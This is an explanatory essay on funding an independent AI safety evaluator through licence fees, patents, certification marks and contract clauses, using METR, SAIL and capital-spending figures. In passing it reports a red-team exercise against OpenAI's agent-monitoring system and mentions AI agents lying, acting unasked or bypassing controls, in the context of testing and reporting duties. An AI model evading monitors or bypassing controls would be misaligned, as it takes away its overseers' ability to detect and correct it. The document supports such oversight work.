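# Funding an independent AI safety institution through licence fees and commercial contracts

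## What an AI safety institution does and who pays for such work

An AI safety institution is an independent body that sets safety rules for artificial intelligence, tests AI systems, or certifies that a system or its maker meets a standard. Some belong to governments, like the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are small nonprofits. Their richest potential funders are the companies whose systems they examine. One proposal is for an institution to license something these companies want, such as software or a mark of approval, in return for a fee and a promise to follow certain safety rules.

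Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose models. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes frontier models as advanced AI that can perform a broad range of functions, unlike systems that make predictions for one kind of decision. A developer tests its own models before release and usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and reports the test results.

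An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems or a developer's safety practices and reports what it finds. Demand for outside evaluators jumped in September 2026, when executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The pledge is voluntary and left open how to fund the evaluators.

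### Standards, tests, audits and certificates

Setting a standard means writing down what counts as good enough before anyone looks at a particular product. Standards can also apply to the evaluators themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. Governments' work on standards is at a similarly early stage. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) reports that an international network of such institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance.

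Evaluating means giving an AI system questions or scenarios and analysing how it responds. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, expects external evaluators to help confirm that a company's internal tests measure risk effectively. But the science of evaluation is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to many interacting agents adds more sources of variance. Test suites will therefore probably need continuing funding, because they have to be rebuilt as the systems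 change.

Auditing covers the company as well as the model. An auditor compares a developer's security, monitoring and internal use of AI with a standard or with the developer's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. In a recent example, one employee of METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Such work needs access that only the developer can grant. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that most outside evaluators have so far tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern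 the models internally. They want evaluators to have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

Certification is the formal last step, in which a body declares that a product or firm meets a standard and often lets the firm display a mark saying so. Certificates are useful for what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves even after the purchase. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* applies the idea to AI, where buyers rely on test scores as a stand-in for capabilities they cannot check. The classic precedent for certification is Germany's TÜV, a family of inspection bodies that now covers everything from cars to medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV to a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs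 founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

### Private licences and government licences

The word "licence" covers two quite different things.

In a private licence, an owner permits someone to use its property on stated conditions. For example, an author can attach the ready-made Creative Commons share-alike licence to a work, which lets anyone copy and adapt it without paying a fee. The two main conditions are that they credit the original and release any adaptation on the same terms. The second condition also binds people who never dealt with the original owner, because anyone who adapts an adaptation must follow it too. A safety institution's licence would add a fee and safety duties, and would be signed by a company, the licensee.

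A government licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The closest equivalent for frontier AI came in June 2026, when the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet of a de facto US licensing regime, though one with no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

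A developer that refuses a private licence loses only the use of what the owner was offering and can still build and sell AI, whereas a developer without a required government licence is not allowed to go ahead. A private licensor therefore has only as much influence as its property is worth to the developer.

### Five ways to pay

Money for this kind of work can come by five routes:

1. In philanthropy, a foundation or a wealthy person gives money, normally for a fixed period or project, and receives no product in return. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, lists a grant of $200,000 for Apart Research to run a six-month task force on AI manipulation.
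2. With a government budget, the state allots tax money to an institute, as the United Kingdom did when it gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million, a case that *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) cites.
3. Under a direct contract, the developer hires the evaluator and pays it for a piece of work.
4. With a compulsory levy, the law orders companies to pay a set charge to a named body, whether or not they like what that body does.
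5. With licence fees, a company pays the institution for permission to use its property, typically for as long as the use goes on.

The third and fifth routes both involve a contract with the company, but they differ in who owns the work. OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics questions from Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a benchmark called FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those questions and can see both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Under a licence, Epoch AI would have kept the questions and charged OpenAI to use them, and it could have charged other developers too.

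In practice, these sources of funding overlap. The Apart Research grant is private charity, but it pays for evaluations that the European Union's AI Office needs to enforce the law. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, says the British and American government institutes used benchmarks from its grant programme when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Epoch AI accepts gifts but also sells research, a small example of commercial income paying for public work. According to its *support us* page, it charges at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit mainly into free public research.

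Venture capital is a temporary source of funding rather than a sixth route, because investors expect a return that has to come out of what customers pay later. An institution that raises it must still work out who those customers will be. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

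### Who pays now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, is the most systematic count so far. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves at most about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly across developers, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

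Funding for the outside evaluators also comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. If one of those funders withdrew, several evaluators could lose money at once.

The researchers could see only what evaluators and funders disclose, so actual funding could be more or less concentrated than these numbers suggest. The 68% is also a share of entries on a list. A quick benchmark run and a three-week exercise presumably count as one entry each, so the figure is a poor guide to how money or effort is divided. Developers also write the system cards, so they choose what to cite. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and argues that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and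 what becomes public.

A 2026 conference paper in the publication list of MCML, a German machine learning research centre, compared how developers and third parties report on AI's effects on society. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, while developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial. System cards, which developers produce around a release, therefore seem to show only part of the work that outsiders do.

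METR is the best-documented case of an evaluator funded by donations. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 inside another nonprofit. It later became independent. Its tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* entry, shows contributions of $13.6 million, or 99.7% of revenue, and expenses of $8.2 million, about half of which went on pay. It reported no revenue from programme services or royalties, where one would expect contract work and licence fees to appear.

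Donations then grew very fast. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in all. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

That is about five times the 2024 contributions, but the filing covers one year, while donors may pay out a commitment over several. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, more than all the contributions METR recorded for that year, so at least part of that earlier award must fall outside the 2024 accounts. Even spread over four years, $71 million would comfortably exceed what METR spent in 2024. Hiring may now limit METR more than funding does. Business Standard reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to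 find enough researchers, and CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time staff.

To protect its independence, METR accepts no funding from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?* page, no gifts from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, METR discloses that developers give it significant free tokens for using their models, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Its accounts therefore understate what the work costs, and the companies it evaluates cover part of the difference.

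It's unclear whether many other evaluators could copy this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks mainly at Africa, argues that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but are poorly suited to sustaining a permanent team, dedicated computing power and a multi-year mandate. An evaluator needs all three to follow a model through its updates. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. METR seems to have avoided this problem by raising a lot of money in a year when AI safety was in the news, but donors may lose interest.

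Developers could easily afford to fill the gap. Anthropic has agreed to pay one outside evaluator directly, but concedes that no settled system exists for funding such work and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the difficulty to CNBC, saying that an auditor might wonder whether an unfavourable report would lose it business.

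With licence fees, an institution would not have to ask donors for money every year, and it could collect from many companies at once. But it would still be scrutinising the companies that pay it, and a licensee that can cancel has some of the same leverage as a client that can change auditors. This leaves open whether licence contracts can provide steady income without making the institution lenient.

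## What a private body can license and why a company would pay

An institution that wants to fund itself through licence fees must own something that developers would rather pay for than do without. It could own software, patents, a certification mark, or the weights of an AI model (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves). It could also run a service, such as a suite of safety tests or a shared database of incidents.

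### The most a company will pay

A company's outside option is the best thing it can do without the licence. A developer might build its own version of a tool, buy a rival product or simply go without, and it will choose whichever costs it least. Call that cost C. If F is the licence fee and D is what the safety duties would cost the company, then signing makes sense only when

F + D ≤ C

Suppose, as an invented example, that an institution owns a tool for monitoring AI agents, which a developer could rebuild for $40 million. The developer has a financial reason to license the tool only if the fee plus the cost of the licence's safety duties is no more than $40 million. If the duties cost $25 million, the fee can be at most $15 million. If the institution tightens the duties until they cost $32 million, the maximum fee falls to $8 million. If they cost $40 million, the institution has to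 give the tool away, and if they cost more, the developer builds its own.

Since rebuilding is mostly a one-off cost, the $15 million has to cover the tool's whole useful life, which comes to $3 million a year over five years. Three licensees would together pay $9 million a year, slightly more than METR, the donor-funded evaluator, spent in 2024. But if the tool cost the institution $40 million to build, the $45 million they would pay over five years would leave only $5 million for everything else. If a donor paid for the tool, the full $45 million would be available.

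D covers only the costs that the licence adds. Suppose the developer would have spent $10 million of the $25 million anyway, perhaps because a law or a large customer required it. D then falls to $15 million, and the fee can rise to $25 million. The institution can therefore charge more when its duties change the company's behaviour less, which is an awkward incentive for a safety body.

Companies can also lower C by working together. If four developers split the $40 million rebuild, each would pay $10 million. That is less than the duties alone would cost, so none of them would sign even if the licence were free.

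### Software and the self-propagating licence

Copyright in software belongs at first to whoever writes it, or to their employer if they write it at work. An institution would therefore own a monitoring tool that its staff built, although outside volunteers would keep the rights in their contributions unless they signed them over. Any developer that runs AI agents might want such a tool. But copyright covers the code and not the underlying method, so a developer that refuses the licence can have its own engineers write an equivalent. C is then roughly the cost of those engineers and of the delay.

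Some software vendors sell exemptions from licence obligations. Director-AI, a small commercial package, is free under the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers the software to users over a network to publish their source code. Its vendor also sells a commercial licence without this requirement. A safety institution's licences would be harder to sell, because it would want paying customers to remain bound by their obligations.

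In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose safety duties that pass on with every copy of a program, as the terms of the Creative Commons share-alike licence do with every copy of a work. Their model is the General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote for the GNU free-software project. The GPL lets anyone run, study, change and share a program, but anyone who distributes code containing any part of that program must release their whole codebase on the same terms. Vendrov and Kozak want to replace "free software" with a property like "safe" or "audited by an AI safety org".

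One argument for a self-propagating safety licence is that AI researchers rarely start from scratch. Almost all the code and models they build on carry permissive licences such as MIT, which impose few conditions. If most of this material carried the safety licence instead, the first artificial general intelligence would be more likely to come from people who had accepted the licence's duties.

The licence would combine broad principles with specific clauses that a court could enforce. A committee of respected people from AI safety and policy could decide whether someone had broken it, perhaps by maintaining an automated benchmark for new code. Lawsuits would be a last resort. Vendrov and Kozak find the GPL's record in court encouraging, since judges in several countries have made large companies comply and pay significant damages. They concede that lawsuits wouldn't deter governments beyond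 the courts' reach.

Updating the duties is harder. Many important safety measures probably don't exist yet, so Vendrov and Kozak consider a clause that would require everyone to follow the latest version of the licence. They admit that this might deter too many users to be practical. A company that signed would be accepting duties not yet written, so it would have to treat D as open-ended.

A commenter on the essay objected that large companies carefully avoid GPL software and write their own closed versions instead. He found it hard to imagine software so good, and so hard to replicate, that Google would let such a licence into its private codebase. Big technology companies also have more data and AI engineers than anyone else, so they are best able to rebuild what they refuse to license.

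The authors replied that the GPL is close to a worst case for these firms, because it stops them keeping their software proprietary. They said most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. The exception was a clause on corrigibility (keeping an AI system open to correction), which might give a third party too much control over a company's future. Another commenter said companies could keep all their profits under a safety licence. The objector accepted that he had generalised too quickly.

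The reply shows that D could be small, but it doesn't change C, because Google could still rebuild most AI software. Any fee would also have to stay below C, which is low. Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad safety principles into terms clear enough for a company lawyer to tell whether the company was obeying them.

The GPL's obligation also begins only when someone distributes code. A developer that uses licensed code to train a model in-house and offers the model through a website may never distribute the code. The AGPL covers some of these cases, but the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative points out in *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* that even the AGPL doesn't require a company to prove that the code it publishes is the code it runs.

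### Who owns model weights

Because a model's developer initially holds its weights, a safety institution could license only models it had trained itself, such as a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. A company that refused to buy a licence could train its own model, and might do so cheaply by imitating an existing one. Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca from Meta's Llama weights and answers collected from ChatGPT, and its output resembled ChatGPT's.

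Model makers already attach conditions to the use of their weights. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people download a model but forbid certain uses. One, which covers the image generator Stable Diffusion, forbids using the model to give medical advice. ifrOSS, a German institute for open-source law, lists several of these licences alongside companies' own terms.

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* comes closer to what Vendrov and Kozak had in mind. It prohibits certain uses and sets requirements for anyone who offers the software over a network. Its later-version clause, which AboutCode reproduces in its licence database, lets users choose to follow a newer version, but the prohibited uses still apply if they do. Because users can keep the old version, the publisher can't use an update to impose new duties on people who already have the model.

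Courts might not enforce any of these terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, which would leave the licensor with little to license. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the individual weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

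Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a database of its training data. Developers generally don't own that data, and the United States has no separate right in databases.

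A developer could instead argue that its weights store copies of works it does own. But copyright holders are making much the same argument in their lawsuits against AI companies, so a developer would hurt its own defence by adopting it. The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026, when one participant in *For Approval*, a discussion on an open-source licence-review mailing list, described the belief that weights hold the training data in compressed form as the crux.

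Without copyright, the licensor has to rely on contract law, which binds only those who agreed to the contract. If a licensee posts the weights online, a stranger who downloads them isn't bound. This is a serious problem for a self-propagating licence, which is meant to bind people who never dealt with the licensor. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy.

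A negotiated licence between an institution and one large developer is legally stronger because the developer has knowingly signed it. A duty to let auditors in doesn't restrict copying, so it would probably survive a legal challenge better than a ban on reuse. Even when the material is copyrighted, the owner can sue for infringement only over conditions tied directly to the permission to copy. The licence's other promises have to be enforced under contract law. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how AI companies already use contracts as a workaround to allocate what their systems learn.

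Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even against people using image models to make non-consensual intimate images, though the San Francisco City Attorney sued some of the websites involved. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama but eventually gave up as the copies spread. Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes prohibit harmful uses than rely on private terms. Newman and Sawicki may share their scepticism, since *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) considers penalties for firms that accumulate unenforceable terms.

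Free alternatives are a more immediate commercial problem. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released a new version of OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models that lets people train, modify, redistribute and deploy them. NVIDIA plans to use it for future releases in four of its model families, including Nemotron. A company that can get a good enough model on those terms has little reason to accept a licence that attaches safety duties to a similar model, and even less reason to pay for one.

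### Patents and the Shared AI License Foundation

A patent covers a technique even if someone else arrives at it independently, so a developer can't avoid infringing it just by rewriting code. The developer can look for a different technique, challenge the patent, or use the technique anyway and risk a lawsuit. Patents normally go to the inventor's employer, which in AI is usually a company. A safety institution would have to patent its own inventions or persuade companies to transfer some of their patents. It would also be charging for safety techniques that it presumably wants everyone to use.

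Companies have pooled patents since the sewing-machine industry of the mid-19th century, as Marks & Clerk recount. The closest AI example is the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, which launched in April 2026 with Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft on its board. Each member lets the others use its patents for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. SAIL's stated aim is for money to be spent on AI development rather than patent disputes. It does not cover hardware or end-user applications. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) notes that members must still deal separately with copyright and with outsiders' patents.

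SAIL members pay no royalties. According to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*, participation costs $25,000 a year at every level of membership, with possible discounts for young companies. The Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) counted 11 members in November 2026, which implies at most $275,000 a year in fees, or about 3% of what METR spent in 2024. SAIL would need 328 members to match that spending.

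Companies might be willing to pay more than the low fee. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reported that patent disputes typically cost millions. But the members own the patents, and Scherer cites estimates that IBM holds about 60% of those that qualify for the licence and Microsoft about 32%. If SAIL demanded a large fee or expensive safety duties, those two could license each other directly. The agreement also lets members deal with outsiders, so a company that stayed out could seek a licence directly from IBM or Microsoft. OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI were all outside SAIL in April 2026.

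SAIL's headline figures overstate what members share. At launch it reported that members had filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families (groups of related filings on an invention) since 2019. When Canon joined, the count rose above 62,000. But estimates Scherer cites suggest that only 4.3% of IBM's portfolio, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's would qualify.

SAIL has no way to discipline an unsafe member. Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* lists the only grounds for ending membership or suspending a licence, which include non-payment, a change of control and suing another member over covered technology, but not safety. Under the agreement, termination on any other ground is void. Adding safety duties later would be difficult because a member that votes against an amendment can keep the rights it has received under the old terms.

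The SAIL licence covers safety mechanisms, capability controls and oversight tools, so members can already use one another's patents on these without paying royalties. That weakens the market for an institution selling something similar. If the institution joined SAIL, it would have to license its own qualifying patents to the other members for free, and it couldn't revoke those licences if it left.

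Companies also lose by leaving. A member that withdraws before paying three years of dues loses the licences it received, while those it granted are permanent. C in the limit is therefore higher for a company that has already joined than for one deciding whether to join. A safety institution could use a similar arrangement to keep its licensees, although a careful company would consider this loss before signing.

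SAIL's model was the Open Invention Network (2026), which has cross-licensed patents on open-source software since 2005. The network relied on a small group of funding companies until January 2026, when it introduced annual fees that rise with revenue. Small businesses still pay nothing. Existing members keep their old protection for free, but they must sign a new agreement to cover more than 650 additional software packages and any added later. More than 100 organisations, out of over 4,000 members, had committed to the new programme at launch. An institution that keeps adding to its product could copy this pricing, since a licensee that stopped paying would keep an ageing version and miss the updates.

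A patent becomes much more valuable when companies need it to comply with a technical standard. CMS suggests that the work of European standards bodies on the EU AI Act could eventually lead to such patents. A company that had to meet the standard would then have no good alternative to taking a licence. But owners of these patents often have to promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which would limit the fee and probably also the safety duties that the licence could impose.

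### A certification mark

An institution owns its name and can register a mark that companies may use only if they meet its standard. The most likely customers are developers selling to cautious buyers, such as banks or hospitals. A developer that refuses a licence can sell without the mark, seek a rival one or publish its own claims. The profit it would lose by refusing is close to zero if the mark is new and no buyer recognises it.

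A private body can control the use of its mark without controlling the technology. SALI, a standards body in the legal industry, releases its software under the permissive MIT licence by default. Members may say that they belong to SALI, but they need a licence or a policy approved by its board to use its name to claim that a product conforms to its standards. An AI institution could similarly give away its standard and test software, and charge only for the right to claim that a product has passed.

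With a mark, stricter duties can raise C as well as D, because buyers value the mark as evidence about the product. Suppose a mark adds $30 million to a developer's profit and the duties cost $25 million, so the fee can be at most $5 million. The institution might loosen the duties so that they cost only $5 million, hoping to charge $25 million. But once buyers realised that the mark meant little, the extra profit would shrink, and so would the fee the institution could charge. How well the risk of losing fees protects standards depends on how quickly buyers notice weaker duties, and they may be slow to notice because AI safety failures may be rare or hard to trace. The record of older certification bodies is better evidence on this than an invented example.

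### Tests and incident data

A service stays on the institution's own computers, so the institution can cut off a company that breaks the terms without first winning a lawsuit. AI developers already have this power over their customers. Henderson and Lemley recount that OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. An institution with uncertain copyright may gain more from controlling access than from any clause in the licence.

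A test suite belongs to whoever writes it unless a contract assigns it to a client, as Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI did for FrontierMath. Developers can write their own tests and already run most of the evaluations in their system cards, but they can't produce results in-house that outsiders believe. This favours selling the testing and keeping the questions secret, since a developer with a copy could train its model on them. Automated checks alone may not bring in much. Director-AI advertised a planned price of CHF 1.50 per 1,000 checks for larger customers, so half a million checks a month would cost less than CHF 800.

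An incident database is harder to replace, because no developer can compile a record of its competitors' accidents and near misses on its own. The institution would own the database, but each company would decide whether to share the facts about its own incidents. The first company to join would find the database almost empty, so the institution would probably have to charge little until enough others had contributed. A developer that refused to join could consult public collections such as the AI Incident Database, though these are unlikely to include problems that companies never disclosed. Several developers could also set up a private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum and avoid the duties the institution would impose.

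### A plan to combine licences and certificates

No AI safety institution appears to fund itself through licences that both charge fees and impose safety duties. The closest to a complete plan is the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, which the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative described in about mid-2024. States and AI companies would jointly build a leading AI laboratory as part of a new intergovernmental organisation. The lab would earn money by licensing its technology, leasing infrastructure, selling services and issuing compliance certificates.

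Participating companies would contribute staff and intellectual property in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to the lab's core technology. They would have to work within the lab's safety limits. The lab would raise money without giving investors control, for example by issuing non-voting shares. The first seven companies and states to join would get temporary economic and decision-making advantages.

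If the lab really had the best AI in the world, refusing its licence would be very expensive for a company, so the lab could demand a lot. But it would need at least $15 billion before it had anything to license, and when its planners published the plan, they were seeking early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. They expected the $15 billion requirement to grow five- to tenfold every year unless AI became much more efficient. At the lower rate, it would reach $375 billion after two years. They also hoped the lab would become financially independent within three to four years.

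The lab would also compete with the companies whose compliance it certified. It could gain by failing a rival's model or by being lenient with a partner that supplied its technology, and non-voting shares would not prevent either.

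## Fees, duties and remedies in the licence contract

An institution that owns something worth licensing needs a contract that brings in money and holds the licensee to its safety duties. Lawyers are experienced at collecting licence fees, but safety duties are harder to enforce. A developer that breaches one mostly endangers outsiders, and the institution may suffer no loss that a court would compensate.

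### The fee base and the rate

The fee clause sets a rate and a fee base, which is the quantity the rate applies to. If the clause defines the base loosely, the institution and the company will argue over invoices, and the company will have the advantage because it keeps the accounts.

| Fee base | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | Nothing to measure, and steady income | Charges a start-up as much as Google |
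| Units, such as tests or products | Follows actual use | Companies can save money by using less |
| Revenue | Grows with the industry | AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest |
| Capital spending | Very large, and big listed companies publish it | Misses developers that rent their computers |

Per-unit fees suit a licensor whose product comes in natural units. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, charges partly by the number of names. A safety institution has to choose its unit more carefully, since a developer that pays for each test has a reason to run fewer.

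Commercial royalties usually depend on revenue, but much AI revenue is bundled with other revenue. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* lists AI features among the reasons for Alphabet's growth in the third quarter of 2026, and it's hard to say how much of an advertiser's payment is due to AI. A developer could also keep its most capable model for internal use, which might be dangerous but would bring in no revenue.

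A revenue fee also gives the institution a stake in fast releases. Suppose the fee is 0.5% and a new model would bring in $10 billion a year. Delaying the model by three months for more tests would cost the institution $12.5 million. A flat fee avoids this, and it can still be fair to small companies if it is set in a few broad bands by company size. Only companies near the edge of a band would then have much reason to dispute the accounts. Bands are probably the best choice for a new institution.

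### What 0.05% of capital spending would raise

Koivula and Tlaie proposed financing a pooled fund with a 0.05% charge on AI-related capital spending. Below is what the same rate would raise from three companies' total planned spending for 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending | Fee at 0.05% | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million | 39% |
| Alphabet | About $200 billion | $100 million | 35% |
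| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million | 26% |
| Total | About $565 billion | $282.5 million | 100% |

These plans were current in late October 2026. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected to spend $220 billion. Alphabet kept its range of $195 billion to $205 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta had just raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion. Meta's fee could therefore be as low as $67.5 million.

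The total is about 34 times what METR spent in 2024. But if Amazon left, the institution would lose 39% of its income, leaving it with $172.5 million a year. If it had hired enough people to spend its full income, it would have to cut more than a third of its work or offer Amazon easier terms to come back. It could protect itself by spending only $172.5 million a year and saving the rest.

Companies may not agree to pay this much. Nobody would pay $110 million a year for the monitoring tool in the earlier example, because a developer could rebuild it for $40 million.

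The income would also fluctuate. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, which would have meant a $64 million fee. Its planned spending for 2026 rose from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, which would have added $10 million to the fee. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reports that Jassy gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. Much of the extra $10 million would therefore have come from higher chip prices, with no additional AI for the institution to examine.

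A downturn would probably hit every payer at once. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, and its shares fell after the results. Gerut cites an S&P Global analyst who expected technology companies' capital spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. A fee of 0.05% of that spending would yield $202 million, $395 million and $600 million in those years. If spending fell from the 2026 level back to the 2025 level, the institution's income would roughly halve, but the models companies had already built would still need oversight.

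Basing the fee on company-wide spending has other problems too. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors, satellites and presumably warehouses, so Amazon would pay an AI safety fee even on its satellites. A developer that rents computers from Amazon's cloud business would pay no fee on them, because Amazon bought the machines.

Charging only on AI-related spending seems fairer, but the company then has to decide what counts, and the same data centre can train a language model and store a retailer's sales records. If Amazon classed 60% of its spending as AI-related, its fee would be $66 million, and reclassifying another tenth of its total spending would save it $11 million. It could also lower the fee by leasing data centres or having a joint venture own them, so the definition should cover leased equipment and affiliated companies. A fee based on the number of AI chips a company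 owns or rents might be harder to manipulate, although the institution would have to adjust for newer chips being more powerful.

### Reporting and inspection of the books

Big listed companies publish total capital spending, but usually not the narrower figure that a good licence would use as the fee base. The contract should require the licensee to report that figure every quarter and to let an independent accountant check the records behind it. Otherwise, the institution has to accept whatever number the company sends.

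The fee should depend on a company's past spending rather than its planned spending. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, after spending $51.4 billion in the third. If Alphabet fell short, an institution that had based its fee on the plan would owe the company a refund. The institution can avoid this by charging each quarter for past spending and correcting the fee once auditors have signed the annual accounts.

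Commercial licences often make the licensee pay for an inspection if it reveals an underpayment above a threshold, commonly around 5%. On Amazon's fee, a 5% underpayment would be $5.5 million, enough to pay for an extensive inspection. Inspections should follow a fixed schedule because a small institution may be reluctant to accuse its largest payer of cheating.

### Safety duties, access and publication

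A safety duty has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the licensee has broken it. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague. A usable duty might require the licensee to monitor every AI agent that can change its production code, keep the logs for 12 months, and report within 72 hours any case in which an agent bypassed a control. Without such duties, the institution is only a software vendor with a charitable purpose. Specific duties also help the licensee, because it can work out their cost before signing.

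The access clause lets evaluators check that the company keeps its promises. It should name the systems, records and staff they will have access to, including models the company uses only internally, and set a deadline for answering requests. Otherwise the company could offer a few days with the public version of a model and claim to have cooperated. In return, evaluators should accept strict security rules, since a leak of model weights could do more harm than a missed test. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which evaluators can report attempted interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

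The contract should give the institution the right to publish its findings. If publication needs the company's consent, customers and regulators may never hear about the worst results. The company could have, say, 30 days to point out trade secrets and security holes, and a neutral expert could settle any dispute over what to remove. Dangerous details could stay secret for longer, but the institution should always be able to publish what it tested and whether the company passed. Publication is also one of the few responses to a breach that the institution can use without going to court first.

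### Customers, suppliers, new owners and new standards

A flow-down clause requires the licensee to impose the same duties on its customers or suppliers. Without one, a customer that receives a copy of a developer's model has no duty to keep the safeguards, because the customer never signed the licence. The developer's cloud provider matters too, because it may hold logs that evaluators need, and its contract with the developer may prevent it from sharing them.

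The developer's contracts with these companies should also name the institution as a party that can enforce the duties. Otherwise only the developer can sue, and it may not want to sue a good customer. A small developer can't dictate these terms to Amazon, however. Imposing inspections on everyone who uses a chatbot would also make no sense, so the flow-down clause should cover only those who receive the weights or can alter the safeguards.

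AI changes so quickly that the institution also needs the power to update its standard. A licence without this power would keep requiring the 2026 tests long after developers had learned to pass them. But an unlimited power to add duties would scare off companies, as Vendrov and Kozak feared. One compromise is to limit how much the cost of the duties can grow, for example to 20% a year. A company that expects to spend $25 million on its duties would then know that they can't cost more than $30 million the following year. If an emergency required a larger increase, the company could either accept it or leave.

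A change-of-control clause applies when somebody buys the licensee or its models. Without one, a developer could keep its licence but sell its most capable model to a company that had never signed and so had no duties under it. The clause should require notice before a sale and make the buyer accept the licensee's duties, and it should end the licence if the buyer refuses. The timing matters because courts may not undo a completed sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. The institution also needs a rule against selling itself or its property to a developer.

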